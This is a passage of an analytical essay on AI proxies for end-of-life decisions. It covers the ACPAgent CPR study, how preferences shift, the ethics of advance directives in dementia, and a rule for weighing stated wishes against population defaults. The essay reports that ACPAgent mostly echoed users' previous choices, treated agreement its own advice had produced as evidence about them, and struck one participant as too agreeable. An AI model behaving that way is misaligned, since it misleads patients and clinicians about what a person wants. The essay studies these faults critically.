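Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, gave people this kind of practice with an AI proxy. They built ACPAgent, a prototype that uses the 2024 model GPT-4o, and asked 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train it to make CPR decisions for them. Six of them could not name anyone they would trust to decide. All the participants first watched a short video about advance care planning and received a sheet on the benefits, risks and survival rates of CPR.

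Each participant then chose the daily activities that mattered most to them, such as time with loved ones, and their goals of care, such as avoiding suffering or not being a burden. They also rated, on two scales from 1 to 10, how they would balance a longer life against pain and against cost.

Five scenarios about CPR followed. In the first, the participant has cancer but is managing well, and goes to hospital with a treatable infection. In the second, the cancer has become incurable and they have one or two years to live. In the third, chemotherapy has left them bedbound. In the fourth, they are frail and short of money but reasonably comfortable in a nursing home. In the fifth, they are semi-conscious after a possible stroke, with weeks to live and relatives who disagree.

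Participants recorded their own choice and reasons before pressing a button to see ACPAgent's recommendation. Sim and colleagues chose this order to reduce the risk of over-trust. Participants then said whether they agreed, gave feedback and could change their settings. The software put the settings and the answers from the latest round into the next prompt, without retraining the model.

Participants reported that details of the scenario had influenced 57 of their 75 decisions (76%). Twelve of the 15 participants wanted CPR in the first scenario, but only three wanted it in the last. Their values may not have changed, because the same values could lead someone to want CPR during a treatable infection and refuse it in the last weeks of life.

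The settings are better evidence of a preference shift. Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one. Their choices of daily activities mostly stayed the same, while their goals of care and their ratings for pain and cost changed more. After the nursing home scenario, one woman lowered both ratings from 5 to 1 and explained that CPR would be a "burdensome life-prolonging measure". These revisions are still ambiguous, because some participants changed their settings to steer ACPAgent rather than because their views had changed.

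Other research has also found that values are steadier than treatment choices. *Development of a Dementia-Focused End-of-Life Planning Tool* describes earlier work by the same research group in which healthy older adults wanted different care depending on whether they imagined having pancreatic cancer, heart failure or Alzheimer's disease. In all three cases, the value they voiced most often was not wanting to burden others. Some of this steadiness is unsurprising, since ACPAgent's scenarios gave people no reason to stop enjoying time with their families.

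### Agreement before and after the advice

Participants agreed with 65 of ACPAgent's 75 recommendations, or 86.7%, the same figure that NUS Medicine gives for its early prototype. In nine of those 65 cases, ACPAgent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, but the participant still selected an answer that began "Yes, this aligns with what I would want".

If only the choices made beforehand count, ACPAgent matched 56 of 75, or 74.7%. Sim and colleagues don't report this figure, which comes from a new count of the round-by-round choices in their results.

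The 86.7% measures how often people accept a recommendation after reading the reasons for it. The 74.7% measures how often the system predicts what they would have chosen without it, which is closer to what a proxy must do for a patient who can no longer answer. ACPAgent contradicted its users 19 times, and nine of those times they then accepted its recommendation. A developer who scores a proxy by asking people whether they agree after reading its reasons may therefore count nearly half of its wrong predictions as correct.

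The same choices allow a comparison with two rules that need no AI:

| Method | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| ACPAgent, all five scenarios | 56 of 75 (74.7%) |
| Most common choice in each scenario | 53 of 75 (70.7%) |
| ACPAgent, last four scenarios | 44 of 60 (73.3%) |
| Repeating the person's previous choice, last four scenarios | 43 of 60 (71.7%) |

These differences mean little with so few people, and the most common choice has an unfair advantage because it comes from the same 15 people. It is more revealing that ACPAgent wrote about each person's goals and the new medical facts, then nearly always recommended what the person had chosen last time. In the last four scenarios, its recommendation matched the previous choice 57 times out of 60. Participants changed their choice from one scenario to the next 17 times, and ACPAgent predicted only two of those changes.

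This habit also explains the direction of its errors. In 13 of the 19 mismatches, ACPAgent recommended CPR to someone who had refused it. The scenarios mostly became bleaker, so people moved from wanting CPR to refusing it, while the system kept recommending their previous choice. If the patient in the scenarios had been recovering instead, the same habit would have led it to advise against CPR for people who had started to want it, which is the more dangerous mistake. A newer model may make better use of the scenario. A developer can test this by removing the previous choice from the prompt and measuring how much accuracy falls.

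Another problem is that the prompt included whether the person had agreed with the last recommendation. In a sample output from Sim and colleagues, GPT-4o lists the user's earlier refusal of CPR and "agreement with the bot's recommendation" as signs of consistency. But if the advice produced the agreement, the system is treating its own influence as evidence about the person. Over many rounds, it could grow more confident without learning anything new about her. To prevent this, a proxy should store choices made before its advice separately from those made after it, and learn only from the first group.

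### Learning or giving way

When someone endorses a recommendation that contradicts her own choice, she may have learned something about what she values, or she may have given in to a fluent argument. The earlier questions may also have changed her preference. For example, someone who has just imagined being bedbound may find a nursing home tolerable by comparison.

ACPAgent's users described experiences that fit more than one of these. One said, "I felt the bot was training me to do the ACP properly." Another didn't know how to speak for herself and felt that the system gave her words for her feelings. A well-written paragraph can express a vague feeling accurately or replace it with a clearer one, and the person may not be able to tell which has happened. A third participant found the system too agreeable and wished it had challenged him. Politeness could also have affected how participants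 responded, since about one researcher sat with every one or two of them.

People's choices hint that ACPAgent's advice influenced them. But ACPAgent based its advice on their earlier choices, so the effect of the advice can't be separated from the leanings behind those choices. In the third scenario, 12 people refused CPR. ACPAgent advised five of them to have it and agreed with the other seven. In the next scenario, three of the five chose CPR and none of the seven did. However, all five had wanted CPR in the second scenario, compared with only one of the seven, so they may have been keener on CPR to begin with.

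New material can change people's preferences even without an AI adviser. Kerstholt, van der Zwaard and colleagues (2009), in *Construction of Health Preferences*, asked 183 people to rate three places to die on a 100-point scale. Some participants then rated how much various features of a place mattered to them, while others read or watched personal stories. Rating the features did not change how people rated the places. After the stories, the average rating for a hospice rose from 41.9 to 49.1 among readers and from 52.9 to 60.3 among viewers, and viewers also rated nursing homes slightly higher. Gomes, Calanzani and colleagues (2013), in *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home*, report that the participants were Dutch members of choirs and music associations, and that they also became more negative about dying at home.

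Kerstholt and colleagues think that stories, especially on video, give people a better picture of what might happen. Evidence from real patients makes this plausible. In ten studies that Gomes and colleagues reviewed, 277 of 1,395 patients (20%) changed their preferred place of death. Reasons for giving up on dying at home included uncontrolled pain, being unable to get to the toilet, and naivety about what it would involve. A good story could have warned people about all of these. But stories chosen to make hospices look bad would presumably have moved the choir members the other way.

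The effects can be large. In one trial included in *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, 246 hospital patients with advanced heart failure heard a description of the possible goals of care. Of the half who also received a checklist and watched a six-minute video, 68% would forgo CPR, compared with 35% of the others. The video group also scored higher on a knowledge test, 4.1 against 3.0, so at least part of the difference may have come from learning. Learning would also fit the results of a study of 144 patients listed in *Death in the Digital Age*, in which those with low health literacy moved significantly towards comfort care after a video about advanced dementia.

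### Tests that tell the difference

Nobody can see whether a person has learned or given way, but the two should lead to different behaviour later:

| Test | If she learned something | If she gave way to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again a week later, without the AI | She keeps the new answer | She often returns to the old one |
| Show her an equally good case for the other side | She can say why it doesn't persuade her | She often switches again |
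| Ask for her reasons with the AI's text out of sight | She explains them in her own words | She repeats its phrases or can't explain |
| Give her a new case to which the same reason applies | Her choice fits the reason | Her choice often doesn't fit |

Researchers can test for order effects by giving the scenarios to different people in different orders. If more people request CPR in the nursing home scenario when it comes after the bedbound scenario than when it comes first, the order is affecting their choices. All of ACPAgent's users went through the scenarios in the same order, so we can't tell from their choices whether the order mattered.

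The size of the AI's influence is also measurable. In a study with imaginary cases, researchers could decide by coin toss whether the system argues for or against CPR, whatever the person chose beforehand, and tell participants about this afterwards. The influence of the advice is then

*P*(chooses CPR after advice for it) − *P*(chooses CPR after advice against it).

Suppose 60% of participants choose CPR when the system recommends it and 40% choose it when the system recommends against it. If the advice never leads anyone to choose the opposite of what it recommends, this 20-percentage-point difference means that a fifth of participants would have chosen whatever the system recommended.

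None of these tests is conclusive alone. A lasting answer may only be one the person has got used to, since Hoeffler and Ariely found that repeated choosing makes preferences steadier. People can also easily produce reasons after choosing. A 2026 review, *New horizons in advance care planning*, describes clinicians discovering patients' values through their life stories, but also patients building a story in which their choices follow from their values. The new case is therefore the most demanding test. A woman who says she switched because she couldn't bear to depend on others should also refuse other treatments that would leave her dependent, including any that neither she nor the AI has mentioned.

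One of ACPAgent's users gave a reason that would probably pass. She wanted CPR in four of the five scenarios, although she knew that it seldom works. Thinking back on her husband's death, she said she didn't want her children to feel guilty and wanted them to know that somebody had tried. This reason came from her own life, and the usual counterargument, that CPR would probably fail, doesn't weaken it because she had already taken that into account.

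### When a proxy fits the early answers

Systems that learn from dilemmas often use active learning, in which software picks each question based on how informative the answer is likely to be. If an ill woman's first answers don't make clear how she weighs pain against time, the software asks about that next. This can spare her dozens of questions, but it relies on her earlier answers still being true.

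Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose preferences changed during questioning. Each simulated person compared up to 50 pairs of cases by giving weights to facts about the cases, then changed those weights after 10, 20 or 30 pairs. Some began to consider only the fact that had mattered most to them, some began to consider more facts, and some switched to entirely new weights. The researchers compared two active learning methods with a program that chose pairs at random.

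Before the change, active learning was always more accurate than random questioning. Afterwards, with five facts per case, the better of the two active learning methods usually recovered and overtook random questioning, within ten questions in the easiest condition. With ten facts per case and a late or drastic change, both methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, for the rest of the session.

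The software fits all of the answers together, so if a woman's priorities change after 20 questions, half of the evidence at question 40 still describes priorities she no longer has. Her old answers also determine which new questions she gets. If her first replies suggest that only independence matters to her, the software uses its questions to find out exactly how much dependence she would accept, and may be slow to detect that she has started to care more about seeing her grandchildren.

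The type of instability also mattered. The better method kept its advantage when simulated people had fixed priorities but sometimes gave the wrong answer in close cases. When their priorities varied from question to question, active learning was hardly ever better than asking random questions. People who are still constructing their preferences may be more like the simulated people whose priorities varied.

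Similar difficulties arise with real people. In the kidney experiment with 404 participants, one type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and inferred priorities were both unstable than for people who were stable on both. Keswani and colleagues say the right response depends on why someone changed. If a participant considered fewer facts in later sessions because she was tired, a proxy should rely on her earlier answers, but if she had worked out what mattered to her, it should rely on the later ones. Her choices would look the same in either case, so someone has to ask her why they changed.

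A developer can reduce these risks fairly easily. They can treat the first few dilemmas as practice and repeat the same questions near the end of the session. They can also mix in some random questions, which may reveal a concern that her early answers didn't. If her later answers contradict the early ones, the software should show her both and ask which she stands by and why, before it gives any advice.

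### What the shifts mean for population defaults

This is a good argument against freezing a person's early answers. The woman with the stroke may have been considering the question for the first time when she said five years ago that she would want CPR. Considering a few hard cases might have confirmed or changed her answer.

Following a population default can override people with firm views. Four of ACPAgent's 15 users made the same choice in all five scenarios. One always wanted CPR, and three always refused it. A rule that followed the most common choice in each scenario would have gone against the first user's choice in three scenarios and against each of the others' in two. A defender of population defaults could argue that the default doesn't override anything if people have no settled preference until somebody asks. That is a fair point about someone whose answers keep changing even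 after practice and who can't say why.

Surveys have the same problem, because people also construct their preferences as they answer, usually from a single question, with no practice and nobody asking for their reasons. A large sample averages out individual wavering, but it can't remove the effect of a question that pushes everyone the same way. Among the patients with heart failure, about a third of those who heard only the description chose to forgo CPR, compared with about two-thirds of those who also saw the video. A default based on the first group would be to attempt CPR, and one based on the second would be to withhold it, so someone still has to decide which group was better placed to choose.

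Defenders of individual values must also give up the claim that a proxy simply reads off what was already in the person's mind. But the argument that people exercise authority by acting on reasons they accept as their own doesn't depend on their having held those reasons before anyone asked. A woman who changes her mind after talking to her doctor has still made her own decision, provided the doctor told her the truth and she could have disagreed. The same can hold for advice from an AI system if her new answer passes the tests above.

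A model that nudges everyone in the same direction could still turn its own priorities into a population default, even though each record would look like a personal preference. A health service could check for this by comparing the choices people recorded before and after the advice. If opinion was divided before and nearly unanimous afterwards, someone should find out whether the model had corrected a common mistake or persuaded people to abandon their differing preferences.

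## When earlier values conflict with present interests

A woman who changes her mind after talking to her doctor can usually say why. Dementia may change what she wants and also take away her ability to compare the new wish with the old one, so asking her to explain the change can't settle which wish to follow. A proxy that has stored her earlier statements then has to decide whether they still apply.

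### Margo's directive

Philosophers usually discuss this problem through a patient called Margo. Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, met her when she had Alzheimer's disease and described her as one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still well, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure, her doctors would have to either let a happy woman die or give her treatment that she had refused.

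Dworkin thought they should let her die, and he argued for this from both her autonomy and her well-being. The argument from autonomy goes back to *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986), which asked why anyone should respect a choice that is bad for the person who makes it. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. If that were the only reason, Margo's directive would carry little weight, because people are poor judges of a life they have never led. But we also let people do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking when they would rather not. Dworkin concluded that autonomy protects a person's ability to shape her whole life by her own values. How a life ends is part of its shape, so she must be able to decide in advance how doctors will treat her when she can no longer decide. This is precedent autonomy, the authority of a person's earlier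 competent wishes over their treatment after they lose capacity.

Dworkin argues that a right to decide can cover past decisions as well as present ones. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing but begs for one when he will die without it. If the man is competent when he begs, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. If an accident has temporarily deranged him, and he will be appalled once he recovers, they should withhold it. He would regret the transfusion in both cases, so Dworkin infers that capacity makes the difference, and that a plea made while deranged can't cancel a decision made while competent.

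The comparison proves less than Dworkin needs. Because future regret is present in both cases, the comparison shows that regret isn't enough to justify withholding the blood, but not that it is irrelevant. Margo will never recover and regret the antibiotics, so the argument in her case depends entirely on the claim about shaping a whole life. The Jehovah's Witness example gives no reason to accept that claim to anyone who doubts it.

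Dworkin accepted that his view has "austere consequences". Respect for autonomy would require doctors to deny life-prolonging care even to a patient with dementia who pleads for it. He acknowledged that doctors might be unable to refuse, or might have other good reasons to give in, but said that giving in would violate the patient's autonomy.

Dworkin's conclusion covers fewer patients than this suggests, because it depends on whether someone has lost the general ability to run their life by a coherent set of values, not on whether they can make a particular decision. A woman with mild dementia who can't weigh up an operation may still have that ability, and if she does, her present choices count. Precedent autonomy also requires an actual past decision about the circumstances the patient is now in. A family once persuaded an American judge to end a man's treatment because he had been a vigorous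 person who loved physical activity. Dworkin treats that kind of reasoning only as evidence about the patient's best interests, and the same would apply to a P4's inferences from Margo's emails.

### Critical and experiential interests

The argument from well-being relies on a distinction between experiential and critical interests, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains with two examples. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. They end when the person would no longer enjoy the experience, so there is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she wanted as a child. Critical interests are interests in having what one values come about, whether or not one feels anything when it does. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its preservation,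 so it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies.

Margo has an experiential interest in more pleasant afternoons. According to Dworkin, she also still has a critical interest in not ending her life in a condition she considered degrading, although she no longer remembers thinking so. He ranks the critical interest higher, so he believes letting her die is both what she asked for and better for her.

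The distinction between critical and experiential interests is easier to accept than the ranking of critical interests above experiential ones. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, points out that the smallest gain in someone's critical interests can't matter more than sparing her intense and prolonged pain. If experiential interests sometimes take priority, they might also do so when all of a person's remaining enjoyment is at stake. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, adds that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas Margo's interest in surviving is vital to her now. That is plausible for most people. But a woman who built her life around her intellect may think the damage very great, and relying on Jaworska's estimate would then replace her own view of her life with someone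 else's.

### Dresser's defence of the present patient

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, has opposed this use of directives since the 1980s. She argued in 1986 that a surrogate's decision can affect only the present and the future, so it can't serve interests the patient no longer has. In her view, what is good for a patient depends on what the patient can still experience and care about. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she concluded that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives.

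Her claim about past interests goes too far. Franklin-Hall imagines Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and is fairly content in a care home. The staff let him wander around half-dressed because he doesn't seem to mind. His children are upset because he always thought privacy and propriety essential to living with dignity. If only his present concerns counted, his children would have no complaint to make on his behalf, but most people would say they do. Keeping Mr Amato dressed is only a small burden on him, though, so his case shows that past values count for something without showing that they can justify ending a life that somebody is enjoying.

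Dresser also objects that healthy people who sign a directive may not know what living with dementia would be like, and may be trying to avoid suffering that never comes. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) notes that people usually live for many years after a diagnosis of dementia, and that doctors and carers say patients often adapt to a very different life.

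### Predictions of misery

Studies of dialysis patients provide good evidence of this kind of mistake. In a 1978 study, patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed it would be 0.39. The patients might have been exaggerating, perhaps to avoid seeming ungrateful to their carers. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, therefore measured mood as it happened. They gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. For a week, the devices beeped at random times, and participants rated their mood at that moment from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

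The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy participants 0.83. The difference was not statistically significant, and the published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about −0.06 to 0.32. The patients may have been slightly less happy, but probably not much. Healthy participants who imagined being on dialysis did not foresee this. According to the British Psychological Society's account of the study, the patients made a similar mistake in thinking they would have been much happier if they had never been ill.

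Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and those who did had been on dialysis for an average of 3.3 years, so the study may have missed people who were coping badly. Riis and his co-authors also excluded anyone with dementia. Someone on dialysis can adapt by learning new routines and remembering that the last session was bearable, but a person with dementia may be unable to do either. That person may also forget what they have lost, which could make contentment easier.

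People with locked-in syndrome think normally but can't speak or move, though most can move their eyes. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a survey in which 35.8% of healthy people would want treatment withdrawn if they were locked in, and another 38.9% were unsure. Yet *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 locked-in patients in which 72% said they were happy and only 7% wished for euthanasia.

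Even so, 58% of those patients would not want resuscitation if their heart stopped. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% were happy and would refuse resuscitation, because the 72% who were happy and the 58% who would refuse add up to 130%. These people had some reason for refusing other than a mistaken view of what their lives were like.

Adaptation to locked-in syndrome is common but far from universal. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, which followed patients for six years, reports less encouraging results. At the start, 55% of 67 patients had anxiety or mood disorders and 27% had suicidal thoughts, although 67% would accept resuscitation.

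A healthy person's forecast of misery may therefore be wrong. If it is, a refusal of treatment based on it carries much less weight, but a refusal made for another reason is unaffected. Margo's contentment removes her reason for refusing the antibiotics if she wrote "I would be frightened and unhappy", but not if she wrote "I don't want my life to end without my mind, however cheerful I seem". So a proxy that interviews people should ask what they expect dementia to be like, and whether they would still refuse treatment if that expectation turned out to be wrong.

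### Values that survive dementia

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska objects to Dworkin for a different reason. She argues that some people with dementia can still form critical interests, and that some still have the capacity for autonomy. A person can have values without the memory and planning needed to act on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may care about her family and be able to say why they matter, but be too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska thinks the woman's surrogate should arrange it for her, in the service of the values she has now.

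To value something in this sense, a person must see it as good or right, not merely like it. Jaworska later required only caring, which involves a lasting emotional attachment but no such judgment. So whether Margo's directive governs depends on more than her cheerfulness. If she values her friends' company, her present values come first and the doctors should give her the antibiotics. If she only likes sweet food and sunshine, she may not meet even Jaworska's later requirement.

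This view doesn't always favour treatment. Jaworska describes Mr O'Connor, a devout man who believed life-saving care should never be withheld. As Alzheimer's disease weakened his ability to reason, most of his religious beliefs faded. His wife has died, and he now says he is ready to die too. Anyone who thinks Margo's present outlook should override her directive has to explain why Mr O'Connor's present outlook shouldn't override his earlier faith.

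Franklin-Hall thinks Jaworska is right that present values matter but wrong to let them exclude all earlier ones. His example is Ms Bell, who always wanted to keep certain heirlooms in the family. At 85, with advanced dementia, she is happily giving them to neighbours. On Jaworska's later view, the old wish is irrelevant because Ms Bell still cares about pleasing people. But if she no longer cared about anything by 88, the wish would become relevant again, when it was too late to keep the heirlooms in the family.

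His alternative is to consider each value separately. When a healthy person drops a value, others can ask her why, and her present view replaces the old one. When illness has destroyed a person's ability to understand an old value, she hasn't reconsidered it, so it remains hers alongside whatever she has come to care about since. Mr O'Connor's faith and his grief would therefore both count. This seems truer to such patients than either extreme, but whoever decides for them must still weigh the old values against the new, which is the hardest part.

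Franklin-Hall proposes a thought experiment in which the woman, as she was just before she became ill, watches her present life and sympathises with her present concerns. Franklin-Hall asks what she would want, knowing that she is about to take her later self's place.

An AI proxy could try to simulate this conversation, but the answer might reflect the model's leanings more than hers. An interviewer can approximate the conversation more closely while she is well, by showing her films of several people with dementia, some contented and some distressed, and asking what doctors should do if she became like each of them. Showing her both matters because a single video can shift people's choices substantially, as the trial with heart failure patients showed.

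### Whether Margo is still the same person

A more radical objection is that the woman who signed the directive no longer exists. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection, through things like memory, intention and character, and that this comes in degrees. Margo has very little of this connection to her earlier self. If the loss is great enough to make her a new person, as Dresser suggested in 1986, the directive has no more authority over her than a stranger's would. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and conceded that many of his arguments would fail if it doesn't.

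If Margo were a new person, her savings would belong to somebody else and she would have no husband, which few people would accept. Treating her as a new person also doesn't clearly help her. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that someone who turns into a being without the capacities of a person keeps something like a property right over that being, much as people may decide what happens to their corpse. Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, similarly holds that if dementia produces a new individual, the earlier one keeps rights over the body. Both arguments have the same weakness. Margo, unlike a corpse, has an interest in what happens to her because she can suffer and enjoy things, and having lived in a body first is a weak reason to let its present occupant die.

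Jeff McMahan offers a more moderate version in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He accepts that Margo is the same individual, but thinks that our special concern for our own past and future should weaken as our psychological connection to them does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Margo's interest in avoiding life with dementia had a strength of 10 when she was well, and that a fifth of her psychological connection to her earlier self remains. That interest counts for 2 from her present standpoint, so a present interest of 3 in staying alive would outweigh it.

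McMahan nevertheless sides with the earlier self. He argues that her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life, and that a patient with severe dementia has no strong interest in continuing to live. The second claim is more plausible than it sounds, because someone who forgets each day is weakly connected to the person she will be next year. But it is hard to apply to a woman who recognises her friends and looks forward to seeing them. Jaworska would let a vital interest of the present patient outweigh even a fairly serious interest of her earlier self.

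A weaker connection to one's earlier self is therefore a reason to give an old statement less weight, and how much less depends on how far the person has changed. The statement's date isn't enough to judge this, because a woman may change less in ten years of ordinary ageing than in one year of dementia.

### Experiences nobody can judge in advance

Even a well-informed person may be unable to foresee life with dementia. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it will be like until she has it, and if it changes what she cares about. Her examples include fighting in a war, having a first child and gaining sight after a life of blindness. In *Whose Preferences?* (2020), Paul agrees with the philosopher Emily Walsh that dementia can be such an experience.

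Paul discusses Mrs Black, whose advance directive refused life-prolonging treatment if she ever stopped recognising her family and friends. She no longer recognises them, but she is content and wants treatment. Paul argues that the earlier and later Mrs Black share no higher-order preference that could settle the conflict between her past and present preferences. Paul concludes that her family shouldn't treat the directive as a guide to what she wants, or blame themselves for failing to reconcile the two.

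This is a strong argument against reading a directive as a prediction. It is weaker against Dworkin, who regarded the directive as a decision and expected the later patient to disagree with it. If no neutral standpoint exists, Mrs Black's present preference isn't neutral either.

A person can refuse an experience without knowing what it is like. Someone may decline to become a heroin addict without wondering whether she would enjoy it. Persad observes that on Paul's own theory, a person who doesn't value discovering a new self has good reason to avoid transformation. The philosopher Agnes Callard adds that people can welcome one transformation and reject another, depending on what each involves. Persad also mentions that people who have recovered from reversible forms of dementia might be able to report what it was like, though they may not remember it well.

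Paul's argument does limit the kind of reason a person can rely on. A healthy woman can decide that she doesn't want her life to include a stage without her memory, but she can't base that decision on how the stage will feel to her, because she doesn't know.

Persad also warns that weaker directives could lead people to lose good years of life. Someone who fears dementia and can't rely on doctors to follow her directive may choose an assisted death earlier, while she still enjoys her life. The number of people who would do this is unknown, but the risk is a reason for a hospital to say in advance which directives its proxy will follow.

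### What a proxy should do for Margo

These views lead to different instructions for a proxy that holds Margo's refusal of antibiotics:

| View | She seems content | She asks for the antibiotics | Would a population default do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her earlier decision governs | Withhold them | Withhold them, unless doctors have reasons other than her autonomy | No, because she made her own decision |
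| Her present well-being governs | Give them | Give them | Yes, if the default is to treat patients who enjoy their lives |
| Her present values govern | Give them if something she values is a reason to live | Give them if the request expresses such a value | Only if nobody can tell what she values |
| Authority fades with psychological connection | Give the directive less weight | Give it less weight | Not clearly, since other people have no such connection with her at all |
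| Dementia is transformative | Show her family both preferences | Show her family both preferences | No, because it isn't neutral either |

A default based on surveys would reflect healthy people's mistaken predictions about life with severe dementia, and patients who have it can't answer surveys to correct them. The clinical norm of treating works better for a contented patient who left no directive, or who refused treatment in advance because she feared she would be miserable, but it works worse for someone who foresaw that she would be contented and refused anyway.

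So if Margo seems content, the proxy should look for her reason for refusing antibiotics. It should recommend giving them if she refused because she expected to be miserable, or if nobody knows why she refused. If she wrote that the refusal should stand even if she was happy, the proxy should recommend following it. That will trouble anyone who agrees with Dresser that her present happiness should override the refusal, but when Margo made the decision, she considered that she might be happy.

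Her wishes about this may differ from other people's. When Sehgal and colleagues asked dialysis patients in 1992 how much leeway a surrogate should have to override their directives, 39% said none and 31% said complete leeway. An interviewer should therefore ask everyone whose directive refuses treatment in dementia what should happen if they later seem happy, and what should happen if they ask to live.

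If Margo asks for the antibiotics, the proxy should not recommend withholding them solely because of her directive. Persad, who defends directives, thinks an explicit request could change the case, and that even Dworkin's view may require doctors to honour such a request from a patient whose dementia isn't severe. These requests are rare in severe dementia, but Seana Shiffrin's reply to Dworkin supports listening to them when they occur, because she thinks control over one's own experience deserves protection in anyone who can still make choices. Defenders of Dworkin answer that a choice expressing lifelong values matters far more than a momentary preference. That may be true, but a mistaken refusal to treat would kill a woman who is asking to live, and Dworkin's argument is weakest for patients who will never recover.

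The opposite conflict could arise for the woman with the stroke. While she is unconscious, she has no new wishes that conflict with her request for CPR. But suppose she wakes, unable to speak, and keeps pushing away her feeding tube. She may be rejecting life in this condition, or the tube may hurt. On all of these views, the proxy has a reason to find out which before it recommends anything. It should ask the staff to treat her pain, try a more comfortable tube and note whether she still pushes it away when she is calm. Her old request was about restarting her heart, so the proxy should not present it as consent to the tube.

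## Combining a person's stated values with a population default

A proxy can combine what the woman with the stroke said with what people like her want, much as doctors combine a test result with how common the disease is. If two tests are equally accurate, a positive result is more likely to be a false alarm for the rarer disease. In the same way, a recorded request for CPR is more likely to be a mistake if few people in that condition want CPR.

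### The rule

Let *s* be the share of similar people who want the treatment, and *q* the chance that a recorded answer of this kind reflects the person's settled preference. If she said yes, the probability *w* that she wants the treatment follows from

*w* / (1 − *w*) = *s* / (1 − *s*) × *q* / (1 − *q*).

The proxy starts with the odds in the population. If the person said yes, it multiplies them by the odds that her answer is right. If she said no, it divides them by those odds instead.

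Suppose that 20% of people like the 74-year-old woman would want CPR after such a stroke. The odds are then 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. If *q* is 75%, her request triples the odds to 0.75, which gives a 43% chance that she wants CPR, and the proxy would recommend against it. If *q* is 90%, her request multiplies the odds by nine, to 2.25, which gives a 69% chance, and the proxy would recommend CPR. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, and the recommendations treat both possible mistakes as equally bad.

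Even though she asked for CPR and such requests are 75% reliable, she is more likely not to want it, because most people like her don't. Of 1,000 people like her, 200 want CPR and 800 don't. If answers are right 75% of the time, 150 of the 200 ask for CPR, but so do 200 of the 800 by mistake. Of the 350 people who ask for it, only 150 (43%) want it.

When both mistakes are equally bad, her request prevails only if *q* is higher than the share of people who want the opposite, here 80%. In the Swiss survey, about 95% of people would forgo all life-prolonging measures after a probably permanent loss of capacity. A request for such measures would then have to be more than 95% reliable to prevail.

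### Estimating the two numbers

The value of *q* should describe how reliable answers of this kind are in general, given how the interviewer asked, how long ago, and whether the person knew the facts. An unusual answer is not a reason to lower *q*, because the rule already allows for that through *s*, and lowering *q* as well would count the same doubt twice.

The American survey that repeated its question after six years gives a rough idea of *q* for an old answer. About a quarter of all respondents accepted life-prolonging treatment, compared with half of those who had accepted it before. An earlier yes therefore tripled the odds of acceptance from 1:3 to 1:1, as an answer with a *q* of 75% would. This is only a loose guide to *q* for a remark about CPR, but it suggests 75% is a more realistic starting point for her than 90%.

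A confirmed answer is much stronger evidence. If she had asked for CPR twice, and each answer had an independent 75% chance of being right, the odds would be 0.25 × 3 × 3, or 2.25, and the chance that she wants CPR would again be 69%. The second answer adds much less if both come from the same mistake, as when someone asks for CPR every time because she believes it usually works.

*q* is much harder to estimate for other kinds of evidence. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* questions how anyone would verify that sources such as browsing and purchase history predict a patient's preferences. It adds that social media algorithms can shape people's preferences, so a "like" may partly reflect what the platform showed them. A developer who can't estimate *q* for a source should leave that source out of the calculation and,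 at most, let the family read it.

The population figure can also be inaccurate, because some survey answers are mistakes. If 20% of respondents ask for CPR and everyone answers wrongly 10% of the time, only 12.5% really want it. With a *q* of 90%, her chance of wanting CPR is then 56%, not 69%. A developer can also accidentally count the same evidence twice. If *s* comes from people who resemble her and who also once asked for CPR, it already reflects her request, and the proxy shouldn't multiply by *q* / (1 − *q*) again.

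### When one mistake is worse than the other

If wrongly withholding CPR is again *k* times as bad as wrongly giving it, the proxy should recommend CPR when the odds that she wants it are greater than 1 / *k*. With 20% of similar people wanting CPR, this gives:

| Wrongly withholding CPR is | With no statement | A request for CPR prevails if *q* is above | A refusal prevails if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
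| Half as bad | Withhold | 89% | Not needed |
| Equally bad | Withhold | 80% | Not needed |
| 3 times as bad | Withhold | 57% | Not needed |
| 9 times as bad | Give CPR | Not needed | 69% |
| 19 times as bad | Give CPR | Not needed | 83% |

If the request made by the woman with the stroke leaves a 43% chance that she wants CPR, the proxy should recommend it as long as wrongly withholding it is more than a third worse than wrongly giving it. That is a fairly small difference, and many people would agree that withholding is that much worse, but someone who dreads surviving with severe brain damage would not.

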